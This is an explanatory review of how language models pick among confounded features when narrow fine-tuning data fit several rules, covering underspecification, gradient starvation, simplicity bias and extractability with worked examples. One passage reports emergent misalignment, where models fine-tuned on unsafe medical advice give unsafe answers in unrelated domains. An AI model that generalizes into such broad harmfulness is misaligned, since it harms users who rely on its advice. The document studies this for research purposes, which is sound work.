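# Predicting which feature a language model learns when narrow fine-tuning data fits several rules

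## What it means for training data to leave the rule open

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers call this stage pretraining. They then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. For a chat model, this dataset is typically a list of prompts, each with the response the developer wants. Narrow fine-tuning uses examples that all come from one small topic or task, such as medical questions.

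Developers fine-tune a model so that it will apply what it learns to prompts outside the dataset, and its behaviour on those prompts depends on which rule it has learned. A rule here is any way of getting from inputs to behaviour. Rules use features, which are properties of a text, or of the speaker the text implies, that a model can detect and act on, such as the language, the era or a repeated word. Training data are underdetermined when two or more different rules fit the examples equally well. The features behind those rules are confounded, meaning that they always occur together in the examples.

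Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 300 questions and answers about chemistry, all in English, and every answer could have come from a French chemist around 1850. The speaker works in Paris, gives carbon a weight of 6, as chemists commonly did at the time, and uses the word "carbolic" in every answer. The model could have learned to answer as a French person, as a person of the nineteenth century, as a chemist, or just to write "carbolic" a lot. All four descriptions are true of all 300 answers. If somebody then asks the model for a soup recipe, or asks who governs its country, it will still respond in some definite way, but something other than those 300 answers must determine which of the four it learned.

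Training a language model on outdated bird names can induce a nineteenth-century persona, meaning that the model consistently behaves as if someone of that time were answering. This earlier result, cited in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), helped make the question pressing. Ordinary training data can have a similar problem. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that a range of frontier and open models had learned unintended patterns from their post-training data, which turns a raw model into an assistant. Developers assemble this data from many sources, each with its own purpose, and may never audit the whole.

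### Counting the rules that fit

Turning the chemist example into a sorting task shows how many rules can fit the same data. The chemist's 300 answers are labeled X, and 300 answers by a present-day Canadian gardener who never writes "carbolic" are labeled Y. Each of the four features (French, nineteenth-century, chemist, "carbolic") can be present or absent, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible kinds of passage. The training set covers only two of them, the kind with every feature and the kind with none. A complete rule has to assign X or Y to all sixteen, but the other fourteen can each have either label, so 2^14 = 16,384 rules fit the data perfectly. All of these rules would also get a perfect score on a held-out test set from the same two sources.

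Most of these rules are silly. For example, some give X to a French baker of 1850 but Y to the same baker once the word "carbolic" appears. Requiring that an extra chemist-like feature never turn an X into a Y removes about 99% of the candidates and leaves 166. These still include "French", "nineteenth-century", "chemist" and "carbolic" as separate rules, along with "all four together", "any one of them" and "at least two", so the requirement doesn't answer the developer's question.

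More data of the same kind makes no difference: 30,000 of the chemist's answers would cover the same two combinations. A new kind of passage does help. If the developer adds nineteenth-century German chemists who write "carbolic" and gives them all one label, the count halves to 8,192. Noticing a fifth feature, on the other hand, raises the original count to 2^30, a little over a billion, and a real model can detect far more than five. (The original 300 answers, with no gardener for contrast, cover a single combination and pin down even less.)

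*Words as Difference Makers* (2026), a paper on how language models determine causal structure in text, considers a minimal case in which two tokens (the word-pieces a model reads) always appear together and in the same order. As long as no training text breaks this pattern, one can attribute the relevance to either token or to both. The paper adds that a model assuming elaborate structure without evidence often generalizes poorly, so some mechanism has to select a simple structure. Inductive bias is the usual name for whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit equally well. The best-known example is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label.

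### An earlier statement: underspecification

Machine-learning researchers described the general problem before chat models existed. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They found that these predictors can behave very differently once deployed, although developers tend to treat them as interchangeable.

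The simplest illustration in D'Amour and colleagues' paper is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic nearly everybody is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at a rate of β − 1/D, and the early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with five infectious days gives growth of 0.3 a day, and so does a β of 0.4 with ten. The two epidemics look the same for weeks and then diverge, because the second disease infects more people per case. The paper plots two fits that match the same early data but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The fitting procedure returned one or the other depending on the value of D at which the search started.

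The same thing happens in language models. The researchers pretrained five copies of BERT, an early language model, and fine-tuned each copy twenty times to rate how similar two sentences are. Only the random seeds differed. All the models were about equally good, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 between their ratings and human ones. The researchers then measured something the ordinary test does not cover. They checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and whether the gap, across many professions, tracked the share of women who work in each. The correlation with the employment statistics was 0.3 in some models and 0.7 in others. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern. Fifty networks that differed only in their seed had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on standard photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and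 19.7% on heavily pixelated photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

Underspecification differs from a more familiar failure, in which a model scores best on the training data by using the wrong feature. In another group's study, a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink carried real information about the diagnosis, so the best-scoring predictor had to use it, and a second training run would probably reproduce the fault. In an underspecified problem, the rule the developer wants and the rule the developer fears score equally well. The chemist example is underspecified, so a high held-out score is no evidence about which rule the model learned.

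Random seeds can't be the only thing that determines which feature a model learns, though. If they were, the chemist model would learn the French feature on one run and the Victorian feature on the next, and nobody could predict which. Measuring how often the learned feature changes between runs requires a test that shows which one a particular run has learned.

### The two-by-two grid

The standard test takes two confounded features at a time and lays out their four combinations. For nationality and era:

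| | Nineteenth century | Present day |
|---|---|---|
| **French** | training examples, labelled X | conflict case |
| **Not French** | conflict case | training examples, labelled Y |

The experimenter trains the model on one diagonal of the grid and tests it on the other. The test inputs are conflict cases, on which the confounded features point to different answers. If the model follows nationality, it should answer X for a present-day French passage and Y for a German passage from 1850. If it follows era, it should give the opposite answers.

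*Measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, a study done partly with an automated research system at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, applies this design to many pairs of features. In its opening example, the training set consists of Spanish passages containing computer code and English passages of prose, so "Spanish or English" and "code or prose" fit the labels equally well. A language model fine-tuned on this set sorted the conflict cases, Spanish prose and English code, by language.

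To turn the answers into a number, the study uses log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of one label divided by the probability of the other. The unit is the nat; 3 nats means odds of about 20 to 1. Let p be the probability of X that the classifier gives to a nineteenth-century German passage, and q the probability of X that it gives to a present-day French one. The margin for era over nationality is then

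½ [ ln(p / (1 − p)) − ln(q / (1 − q)) ],

with each log-odds term averaged over many passages. A positive margin means that the classifier follows era, and a negative one that it follows nationality. With invented values of p = 0.95 and q = 0.10, the terms are 2.94 and −2.20, and the margin is about 2.6 nats in favour of era.

Both conflict cells are necessary because a classifier that answers X to nearly everything would appear to follow era on the German passages and nationality on the French ones. The formula adds this bias towards X once and subtracts it once, so it cancels. Profession and "carbolic", the two features outside the grid, vary with nationality and era in the chemist data, so the test passages should hold them fixed, for instance by using bakers who never write "carbolic" in both conflict cells. If the features' effects are roughly additive, any effect of leaving out chemists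 and "carbolic" also cancels.

Seeds matter in these experiments mainly when two features are comparably strong. In such cases, the Redwood study found that retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the model learned.

### Conflict cases in free text

A chat model that writes whole answers has no labels X and Y to compare, but it can be trained to show two behaviours instead. The Redwood study trained a model to produce cheerful text for one class of passages and gloomy text for the other, then measured which feature the mood followed on the conflict cases.

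When the training set has only one kind of answer, as with the original 300, the experimenter needs questions whose answers depend on which features the model learned. "Who governs your country?" works for the chemist. "Napoleon III" suggests that the model has picked up both nationality and era. "Queen Victoria" suggests only era, the current French president suggests only nationality, and a reply that an AI has no country suggests neither. One answer is weak evidence, so the experimenter samples many, and a second language model, the judge, grades each against a written rubric. The experimenter then reports the share of responses that show the behaviour, or an average score if the rubric allows partial credit.

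Ye and colleagues use 81 prompts to detect a nineteenth-century persona. Nine ask about the year, and the rest ask about the present day in other ways, such as whether the model is a chatbot or how people light their homes. The judge gives 1 to a reply that gives the date as June 1874 and stays in that period throughout. A reply that coherently describes life in 1923, with motorcars and the wireless, gets 0.5, and one whose only period detail is a brass lamp by the bed gets 0.2. A reply that gives the year as 2023 and adds a hashtag about the telegraph gets 0, because the period words are decoration on a modern answer. The rubric therefore separates learning the era from learning only its vocabulary, which a simple count of old-fashioned words would mix up.

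A judged rate also needs a baseline, since an untuned model may sometimes show the behaviour. Ye and colleagues therefore count an effect only if the score exceeds the upper end of the confidence interval for the same model before fine-tuning. Small effects can still fail to replicate. When they retrained a model on 540 datasets from their collection that had passed a stricter version of this rule, 66% passed it again, and the failures were mostly datasets whose scores were originally low.

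### Which feature, and how far

Even if the conflict cases show that the chemist model learned the era, they may not show which topics will bring it out. One model might answer as if it were 1850 on every subject, while another might do so for chemistry but give a modern recipe for soup. Both extend the trained behaviour along the same feature, or axis of generalization, but they differ in reach, which is how far from the training topic the behaviour still appears. A third model might have learned nationality instead and talk like a present-day Parisian on every subject. It would have the same reach as the first model but a different axis.

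In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measure how far a learned behaviour spreads beyond the training domain. Their persona elicitation rate is the fraction of sampled responses to prompts from one domain that an LLM judge classifies as exhibiting a given persona. They compare the rate in the training domain with the rate in domains absent from the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tune models on unsafe medical advice and then count unsafe answers to questions about cooking, cybersecurity and home repairs. (The broad harmfulness that can follow from such training is called emergent misalignment.) Because the persona is the same in every domain, comparing the rates shows how far it spreads, but not which of several confounded features the model learned. A conflict case from the training topic can't measure that spread.

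Axis and reach overlap more than their definitions suggest. All 300 training questions are about chemistry, so the rule "answer like a Parisian of 1850 when the question is about chemistry" also fits the data, and a model with short reach has arguably learned that rule. It helps to test conflict cases within the training topic before testing other topics, because a modern soup recipe could come either from a model that learned the era but applies it only to chemistry or from one that never learned the era.

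## Why gradient descent prefers some features to others

Much of what researchers know about this preference comes from small networks and image classifiers trained from random weights. They often built the datasets themselves, so they knew which rules fit the training data and could separate the confounded features at test time.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses the term "shortcut learning" for many failures that other groups had reported separately. It defines a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails under other conditions. For example, a classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on. In the paper's toy dataset, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left of an image, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A network could sort these images by shape, by location,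 or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small fully connected network learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape. A convolutional network could not have learned this shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position.

### Two features of different size

Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, repeatedly calculates how the training error would change with each weight and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It favors some confounded features over others even when training logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers it can train.

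Suppose every example labelled X has the feature values (2, 1) and every example labelled Y has (−2, −1). Either feature alone gives the label perfectly. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score, 

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

which is the log-odds of X. On every training example, the score in favour of the correct label is the same number, m = 2w₁ + w₂, called the margin. The training error is ln(1 + e^(−m)). Differentiating it shows that a gradient step of size η changes the weights by

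Δw₁ = 2ηr and Δw₂ = ηr, where r = 1 / (1 + e^m).

Here r is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. Both weights start at zero, so at first m = 0 and r = 0.5. With η = 1, the first step takes the weights to (1, 0.5), and the second to about (1.15, 0.58). The ratio stays at 2:1 because, at each step, the updates to both weights contain the same r.

The larger feature's advantage then grows, because the score multiplies its larger weight by its larger value. After two steps, the features contribute 2w₁ = 2.30 and w₂ = 0.58 to the score, a ratio of 4:1. On the conflict case (2, −1), the score is 2.30 − 0.58 = 1.73 (computed before rounding), so the classifier answers X with a probability of about 85%. On the opposite conflict case, (−2, 1), it answers Y with the same probability. In terms of the two-by-two grid, the margin for the larger feature is 1.73 nats.

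For features of size a and b, the weights grow in the ratio a:b and the contributions in the ratio a²:b². The data don't require these ratios, since a classifier with weights (0, 1) would also label every training example correctly. The preference comes from the scale of the features and from starting the weights at zero. If the developer rescaled the first feature to size 1, both conflict cases would be ties.

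### Gradient starvation

Gradient descent updates both weights using the same error signal r, which shrinks as soon as either feature fits the data. In the example, r drops from 0.5 to 0.076 after one step. Suppose training stops when the margin reaches 5, which means 99.3% confidence in the right label. A feature of size 1 would need a weight of 5 to reach that margin on its own. It ends with a weight of 1 when trained alongside the feature of size 2, and about 0.05 alongside a feature of size 10, although it predicts the label perfectly in all three cases.

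*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for a related effect, in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) gave the term a general definition. They split a network's response into separate directions, or features, each with a strength. One feature starves another if increasing the strength of the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They proved that this happens between two coupled features of unequal strength under cross-entropy, the same error measure as in the derivation. The proof assumes a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights.

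In their simplest experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. The researchers then shifted the points slightly to open a gap of 0.1 between the classes, and the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, dropout, weight decay and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

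To remedy starvation, Pezeshki and colleagues proposed penalising large outputs instead of large weights. They tested this on telling blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images. Accuracy on the group with the worst results rose from 40% to 83%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. In a second test, on coloured digits, accuracy rose from 24% to 68% on data where the link between colour and label was reversed. This is weaker evidence of starvation because even an ideal learner would have used colour. The training labels were noisy, so digit shape was right only 75% of the time, while colour was right 80 to 90% of the time.

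Later work explained the same effect differently. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs each. One input always equalled the label. Another was ten times as large but agreed with the label only 90% of the time, and the rest were noise. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on test data where the large input usually disagreed with the label. Puli and colleagues attribute this to an earlier theorem, which shows that gradient descent on linearly separable data approaches the smallest-weight classifier that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Such a classifier favours large features because they need little weight, and it can fit the exceptions by memorising their noise. Losses that push all margins towards the same value reduced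 the problem.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that the preference can persist even when margins are controlled this way, so the drive for large margins can't be the only cause. In their analysis, linear networks learn the features of the biggest clusters of examples fastest, and those features also keep more influence after training. This lasting influence depends on how much examples vary within a cluster, and cluster size stops affecting it if they hardly vary.

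*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) extends the starvation argument to transformers, the architecture behind large language models. It assumes that the training error curves much more sharply along directions that encode syntax than along those that encode meaning, and supports this assumption with measurements. Syntax then dominates each gradient step, so the model learns meaning slowly.

### Simplicity bias

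Features are easy to compare by size when each is a single number, but size is harder to define for features such as the shape of a bird or the colour of the sky. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) compared features by simplicity instead. They measured simplicity by the minimum number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best possible accuracy from one feature alone. A linear feature needs one piece. In a "5-slab" feature, the two labels alternate across five bands, so the boundary needs four.

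Their main synthetic dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 of the 5-slab kind, and each alone determined the label. After training, the researchers shuffled some features between examples, which destroyed their relation to the label, and measured how well the network still ranked examples of one label above examples of the other. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the score to 0.5, which is chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features left it at a perfect 1.0. The result was the same with 249 complex features, and with several architectures and optimisers. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were learnable.

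The same thing happened with images. Each picture had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a zero with a car or a one with a truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could reach 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. In another experiment, the simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature could give 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple one, and their test accuracy stayed at about 95%, so the preference lowered accuracy even on ordinary test data.

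Shah and colleagues proved a version of their result for a network with one hidden layer and a specially constructed dataset. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) later gave a general definition of features and a more thorough proof for such networks.

### Predictivity and availability

Counting boundary pieces works for features that a researcher has designed, but not for colour or texture. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, looked at what an untrained network already represents. They used images of ten shapes in ten textures and ten colours, and made two of these properties predict the label equally well. To see which one a network represented, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal activations as input, without changing the network.

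The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture. Probes on untrained networks gave the same ranking, with colour easiest to decode and texture hardest. Training sometimes made the less favoured feature harder to decode than before, although that feature predicted the label perfectly.

Hermann and Lampinen also trained a network on data where an easy feature predicted the label less reliably than a hard one. The hard feature was the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is true when exactly one of them is true, so neither input is informative alone. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time and the easy one only 80%, but the network relied more on the easy one.

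In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separated the effects of a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the training label, and its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated datasets of 3,200 training examples from two noisy features and raised the availability of one by multiplying it by a constant. They measured how much more a trained network relied on that feature than the statistically best classifier would.

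When both features were right 90% of the time, networks preferred the more available one. A feature that was right only 85% of the time still had too much influence if it was 64 times larger, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. In images, a feature became more available when it covered more pixels. On photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made a classifier rely more on the bird.

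Linear models showed little of this bias because Hermann and colleagues' features are noisy and sometimes disagree, so only one weighting of the two minimises the error. A fully trained linear model reaches that weighting at any scale, since a feature 64 times larger gets a weight 64 times smaller. The features in the derivation above are perfectly confounded and never disagree in training, so many weightings fit and scale can determine which one the model learns. Networks with a hidden layer were biased even on the noisy data. For a wide network of this kind, Hermann and colleagues derived an approximate formula in which each feature's influence depends on the square of its scale times its separation between the classes, much like the a² and b² above.

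They also point out that "strength" in Pezeshki and colleagues' theory combines predictivity and availability. The Redwood study measures feature strength in language models with an empirical score that doesn't depend on this theory. The distinction between predictivity and availability matters less for the French chemist, because nationality, era, profession and "carbolic" all predict the label perfectly, so any preference among them has to come from something like availability.

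### Random networks already favour simple functions

The explanations so far are mostly about training, but other researchers argue that much of the preference exists before training begins. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 2^7 = 128 ways, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

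They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, a repeat would almost never occur. Instead, a few functions appeared again and again, and the curve that fitted the counts implies probabilities ranging over 39 orders of magnitude. The frequent functions were all highly compressible. This agrees with a general bound,

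P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is approximately the length of the shortest description of the function f, and a and b are constants. Each extra bit of description therefore lowers the maximum probability by a constant factor.

To apply this to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues assume that gradient descent picks roughly evenly among the weight settings that fit the data. Simple functions occupy far more of those settings than complex ones, so training usually finds a simple one. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) tested this account in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* by weakening the bias toward simple functions. They used a different activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit), for which larger initial weights make complex functions more common. After training on 64 of the 128 inputs, networks with the weaker bias made many more mistakes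 on the rest when the target function was simple. A learner that chose evenly among all the functions that fit did no better than chance.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well. The networks preferred simple cues such as colour. Far more of the possible weight settings also gave solutions that used these preferred cues than solutions that used the others.

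The argument makes many of the contrived rules unlikely in the chemist sorting task, where the inputs are four yes-or-no features. A random network should produce "French" much more often than "French, except for bakers who write 'carbolic'". But the argument doesn't favor any one of "French", "nineteenth-century", "chemist" and "carbolic" over the others. Each of these rules copies one input, and the inputs to a fully connected network with random weights are interchangeable, so the four rules are equally probable.

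### Simple for which network?

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) dispute the claim that all neural networks are biased towards simplicity. They gave many architectures random weights and measured the complexity of the resulting functions, for instance by how rapidly the output varied as the input changed. Networks with ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero, produced simple functions at every depth and weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply as the networks got deeper or their weights larger. Residual connections and layer normalisation, both standard in transformers, tended to make the functions simpler or keep their simplicity stable, while multiplying internal signals together tended to make them more complex. Width did not affect complexity.

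The researchers also built a network with no preference among frequencies, and it was practically useless. They conclude that networks favour simple functions because developers have settled on components that make them do so. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), which reviews this literature, Teney and colleagues later designed activations that favour complex functions, and another group found transformers so biased towards simplicity that they fail on some noisy datasets.

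Simplicity also depends on how the input represents a feature. The exclusive-or in Hermann and Lampinen's experiment was hard to learn because the network received the two inputs separately. If an extra input had contained the exclusive-or itself, that feature would have been as easy as its competitor.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a definition that takes the learner into account. They treat learning as compression, where the cost of using a rule on N examples is

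L + N × D.

L is the number of bits needed to describe the rule to a particular learner, and D is the number of bits per example lost to the rule's imperfect predictions. L is estimated from how quickly the learner picks up the rule, so a simple rule is one it learns from few examples. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and loses 0.2 bits per example, while a shape rule takes 500 bits and loses none. The colour rule uses fewer bits in total until there are 2,000 examples, after which the shape rule uses fewer.

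Marty and colleagues tested this on coloured digits with small watermarks, varying how reliable and how complex the features were. The dataset sizes at which networks switched features correlated at 0.976 with the predicted sizes. This revises the earlier picture of simplicity bias, since networks should rely on a simple but unreliable feature only until there is enough data to justify learning a more reliable one. More data didn't always help, because in some settings the networks switched from the digit's shape to memorised watermarks, which would be useless on other data.

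For perfectly confounded features, D is zero on both sides, so the model should learn the rule with the smaller L regardless of dataset size. In the chemist example, the rule with the smallest L for an untrained network is probably "carbolic", because it depends on a single word, whereas recognising the nineteenth century requires combining many words in a complicated way. A language model has been trained on a lot of old and new text before fine-tuning starts, and may already represent the era of a passage in a form that is easy to use. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining lowers L for some rules in this way.

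The logistic regression shows how much the starting weights can matter. Suppose they start at (0, 3) instead of zero, as though earlier training had already trained the classifier to use the small feature. With the same data and step size, the classifier then follows the small feature on conflict cases for more than 500 steps. A short fine-tune would end long before the classifier switched to the larger feature on those cases.

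None of these experiments measures L for "French" or "nineteenth-century" in a particular language model. Researchers have to estimate it from the pretrained model, for example by testing how easily a probe can extract each feature. Intuition about which features are simple is a poor substitute, and a hypothesis based on simplicity bias has been weak at predicting how training one trait changes others.

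## Surface form or meaning: tests on pretrained language models

Researchers have tested whether pretraining changes which features are easiest to use. They fine-tuned pretrained models on data that confounded a surface feature, which can be read directly off the string of words, with a feature that requires some grasp of grammar or meaning.

### Representing a feature and using it

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang et al., 2020) pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 ambiguous classification tasks. In one task, every sentence labelled 1 has a main verb ending in "-ing" and contains the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 have neither. Some label-0 sentences have an "-ing" verb in a subordinate clause, such as "These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase", so detecting "-ing" anywhere in a sentence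 isn't enough to learn the linguistic rule.

The conflict cases came from different sentence templates than the training data. On these cases, the researchers scored each model by the correlation between its answers and the linguistic feature. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic feature, and a score of −1 means it always follows the surface feature.

All the models were versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. The researchers pretrained twelve themselves, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public release, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They first checked whether each model could learn each feature from unambiguous data. Most could, even after very little pretraining, although two of the syntactic features required about 100 million words. On the ambiguous tasks, however, the twelve smaller-data models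 mostly followed the surface feature. Only the public release leaned towards the linguistic features, and it still followed the surface feature much of the time.

Models with more pretraining also needed less evidence to switch from a surface rule to a linguistic one. Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the fine-tuning sentences with ones in which only the linguistic feature matched the label. Models pretrained on a billion words switched to the linguistic rule between 0.1% and 0.3%, those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on a million words never fully switched.

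The results varied a lot between pairs of features. Most models preferred grammar to sentence length even without any of this extra evidence, but they strongly preferred title case (capitalising Each Word Like This) to grammar. The public release usually ignored the word "the", even though the word predicted the label perfectly. A model might still use "carbolic" in the chemist's answers, because that word is rare and closely tied to a subject and a period, while "the" occurs in nearly every English passage and reveals little about any of them.

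The jump from 1 billion to 30 billion words also relies on one released model. Its pretraining data included news and web text that the other twelve models lacked, so the kind of text changed along with the amount.

### Extractability

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed that when a model represents both features, two quantities determine which one it uses: how extractable each feature is after pretraining, and how much evidence the fine-tuning data contain against the surface feature. Extractability is much like the availability of a feature in an image network, except that it depends on what the model learned during pretraining.

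A probe's accuracy can be a misleading measure of extractability. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model. One probe predicted each word's part of speech, and another predicted a tag they had assigned to each word at random. On one layer, the first probe reached 97.5% accuracy and the second 91.9%. The second probe scored this high even though the random tags played no part in ELMo's training, because a probe with enough data can memorise them.

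Voita and Titov instead measured how many bits it takes to send the labels to somebody who already has the activations. In the version that Lovering and colleagues adopted, the sender divides the data into blocks and sends the first block without any help from a model. Both sides then train the same classifier on everything sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block. The total cost in bits is

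L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct labels in the next block),

where t₁ is the number of examples in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and the sum runs over the remaining blocks. A confident, correct prediction costs almost nothing, so L is small if the classifier learns the feature from few examples. By this measure, the real parts of speech cost 96 kilobits and the random tags 515.

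Suppose there are 800 passages with two possible labels, split into blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. Encoding the labels in the first block takes 100 bits for any feature. For an easy feature, the classifier might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the second block and 0.99 on the last two. Those three blocks then need about 15, 3 and 6 bits, for a total of 124. For a harder feature, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.99, they need about 74, 64 and 6 bits, for a total of 244. Both classifiers reach 0.99 by the last block, but the harder feature takes about twice as many bits overall.

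Lovering and colleagues divided the surface feature's description length by that of the target feature, which always determines the label. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract. They updated the whole model when measuring each length, so their measurement is closer to a series of small trial fine-tunes than to an ordinary probe.

They measured evidence as the share of training examples that have the surface feature but not the target feature. At 0%, neither feature appears alone in training, as in the chemist's case.

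They first tested this on a small untrained network that classified sequences of ten numbers. The surface feature was whether the number 2 appeared. When the target was whether the number 1 appeared, which is just as easy, the network learned it with only 0.1% of the examples being counterexamples to the surface rule. When the target was whether the first number equalled the last, which took about a thousand times as many bits as the surface feature, the network kept making mistakes even with a large share of counterexamples.

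They then fine-tuned pretrained models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Each of 20 datasets paired a grammatical feature with a surface feature. For example, the verb might agree with its subject only in sentences that began with certain words, such as "often". For each dataset, they found the smallest share of counterexamples a model needed to become almost perfect. This share was smaller when the grammatical feature was more extractable relative to the surface feature. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical feature was clearly easier to extract, models learned it without any counterexamples.

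This method predicts which feature a model will use from measurements on each feature separately. It could also save work, because ranking 37 features would take 37 measurements, while testing every pair would take 666. The evidence is fairly narrow, though. It covers three grammatical phenomena, and Lovering and colleagues point out that they did not show that extractability causes a model to use a feature. Showing that would require making a feature easier to extract and checking whether this changes which feature the model uses.

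*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) reports the same preference in models trained with rewards for their outputs instead of example answers.

### Ambiguous examples in a prompt

A language model can also pick up a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 sixteen labelled examples that fitted two rules. In one prompt, eight positive film reviews had the label 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews had the label 0. They then tested 1,200 cases where the two rules gave different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews. They compared the base model with a version that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.

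Both the base model and the instruction-tuned model strongly preferred sentiment to features such as length, final punctuation or the word "food". They differed when the task was to decide whether one sentence implied another. When implication conflicted with word overlap between the sentences, the base model followed overlap in 69.5% of cases and the instruction-tuned model in 39.2%. When it conflicted with genre (government documents or fiction), the base model followed genre in 87.9% of cases and the instruction-tuned model in 28.7%.

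Recognising genre requires some understanding of what a text is about, so it is not really a surface feature. The base model seems to have followed whichever feature was easier to recognise, which was sentiment in the reviews and genre in the sentence pairs. This fits extractability better than a general preference for surface form. However, Si and colleagues did not measure extractability, and they note that the idea is hard to apply to prompts.

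The instruction-tuned model's shift towards implication is also weak evidence about pretraining, because the two versions differed in both pretraining data and instruction tuning. The instruction tuning may have included similar tasks.

Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models towards a chosen feature. Replacing the labels 0 and 1 with words related to genre raised the instruction-tuned model's use of genre from 28.7% to 95.5%, but doing the same for sentence length lowered its use from 27.3% to 22.8%. They also replaced half of the examples with ones that fitted only the chosen rule. For word overlap, this raised its use only from 39.2% to 51.9%, so the model largely failed to use the evidence. In fine-tuning, small amounts of evidence had changed which feature RoBERTa used much more sharply, so the use of prompts as a proxy for fine-tuning needs to be tested separately.

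### Sentence structure as a cue

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence, a surface feature that developers might not think to check. They fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre, had its own sentence structure. The wording was deliberately vague. For example, a sentence might link Paris to France with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with".

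The researchers then tested whether the models still completed each fact correctly when they changed the words, or used the structure belonging to another kind of fact. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had these accuracies:

| Version of the sentence | Structure for this kind of fact | Structure for another kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training wording | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | 0.93 | 0.42 |
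| Antonyms | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 0.84 | 0.50 |

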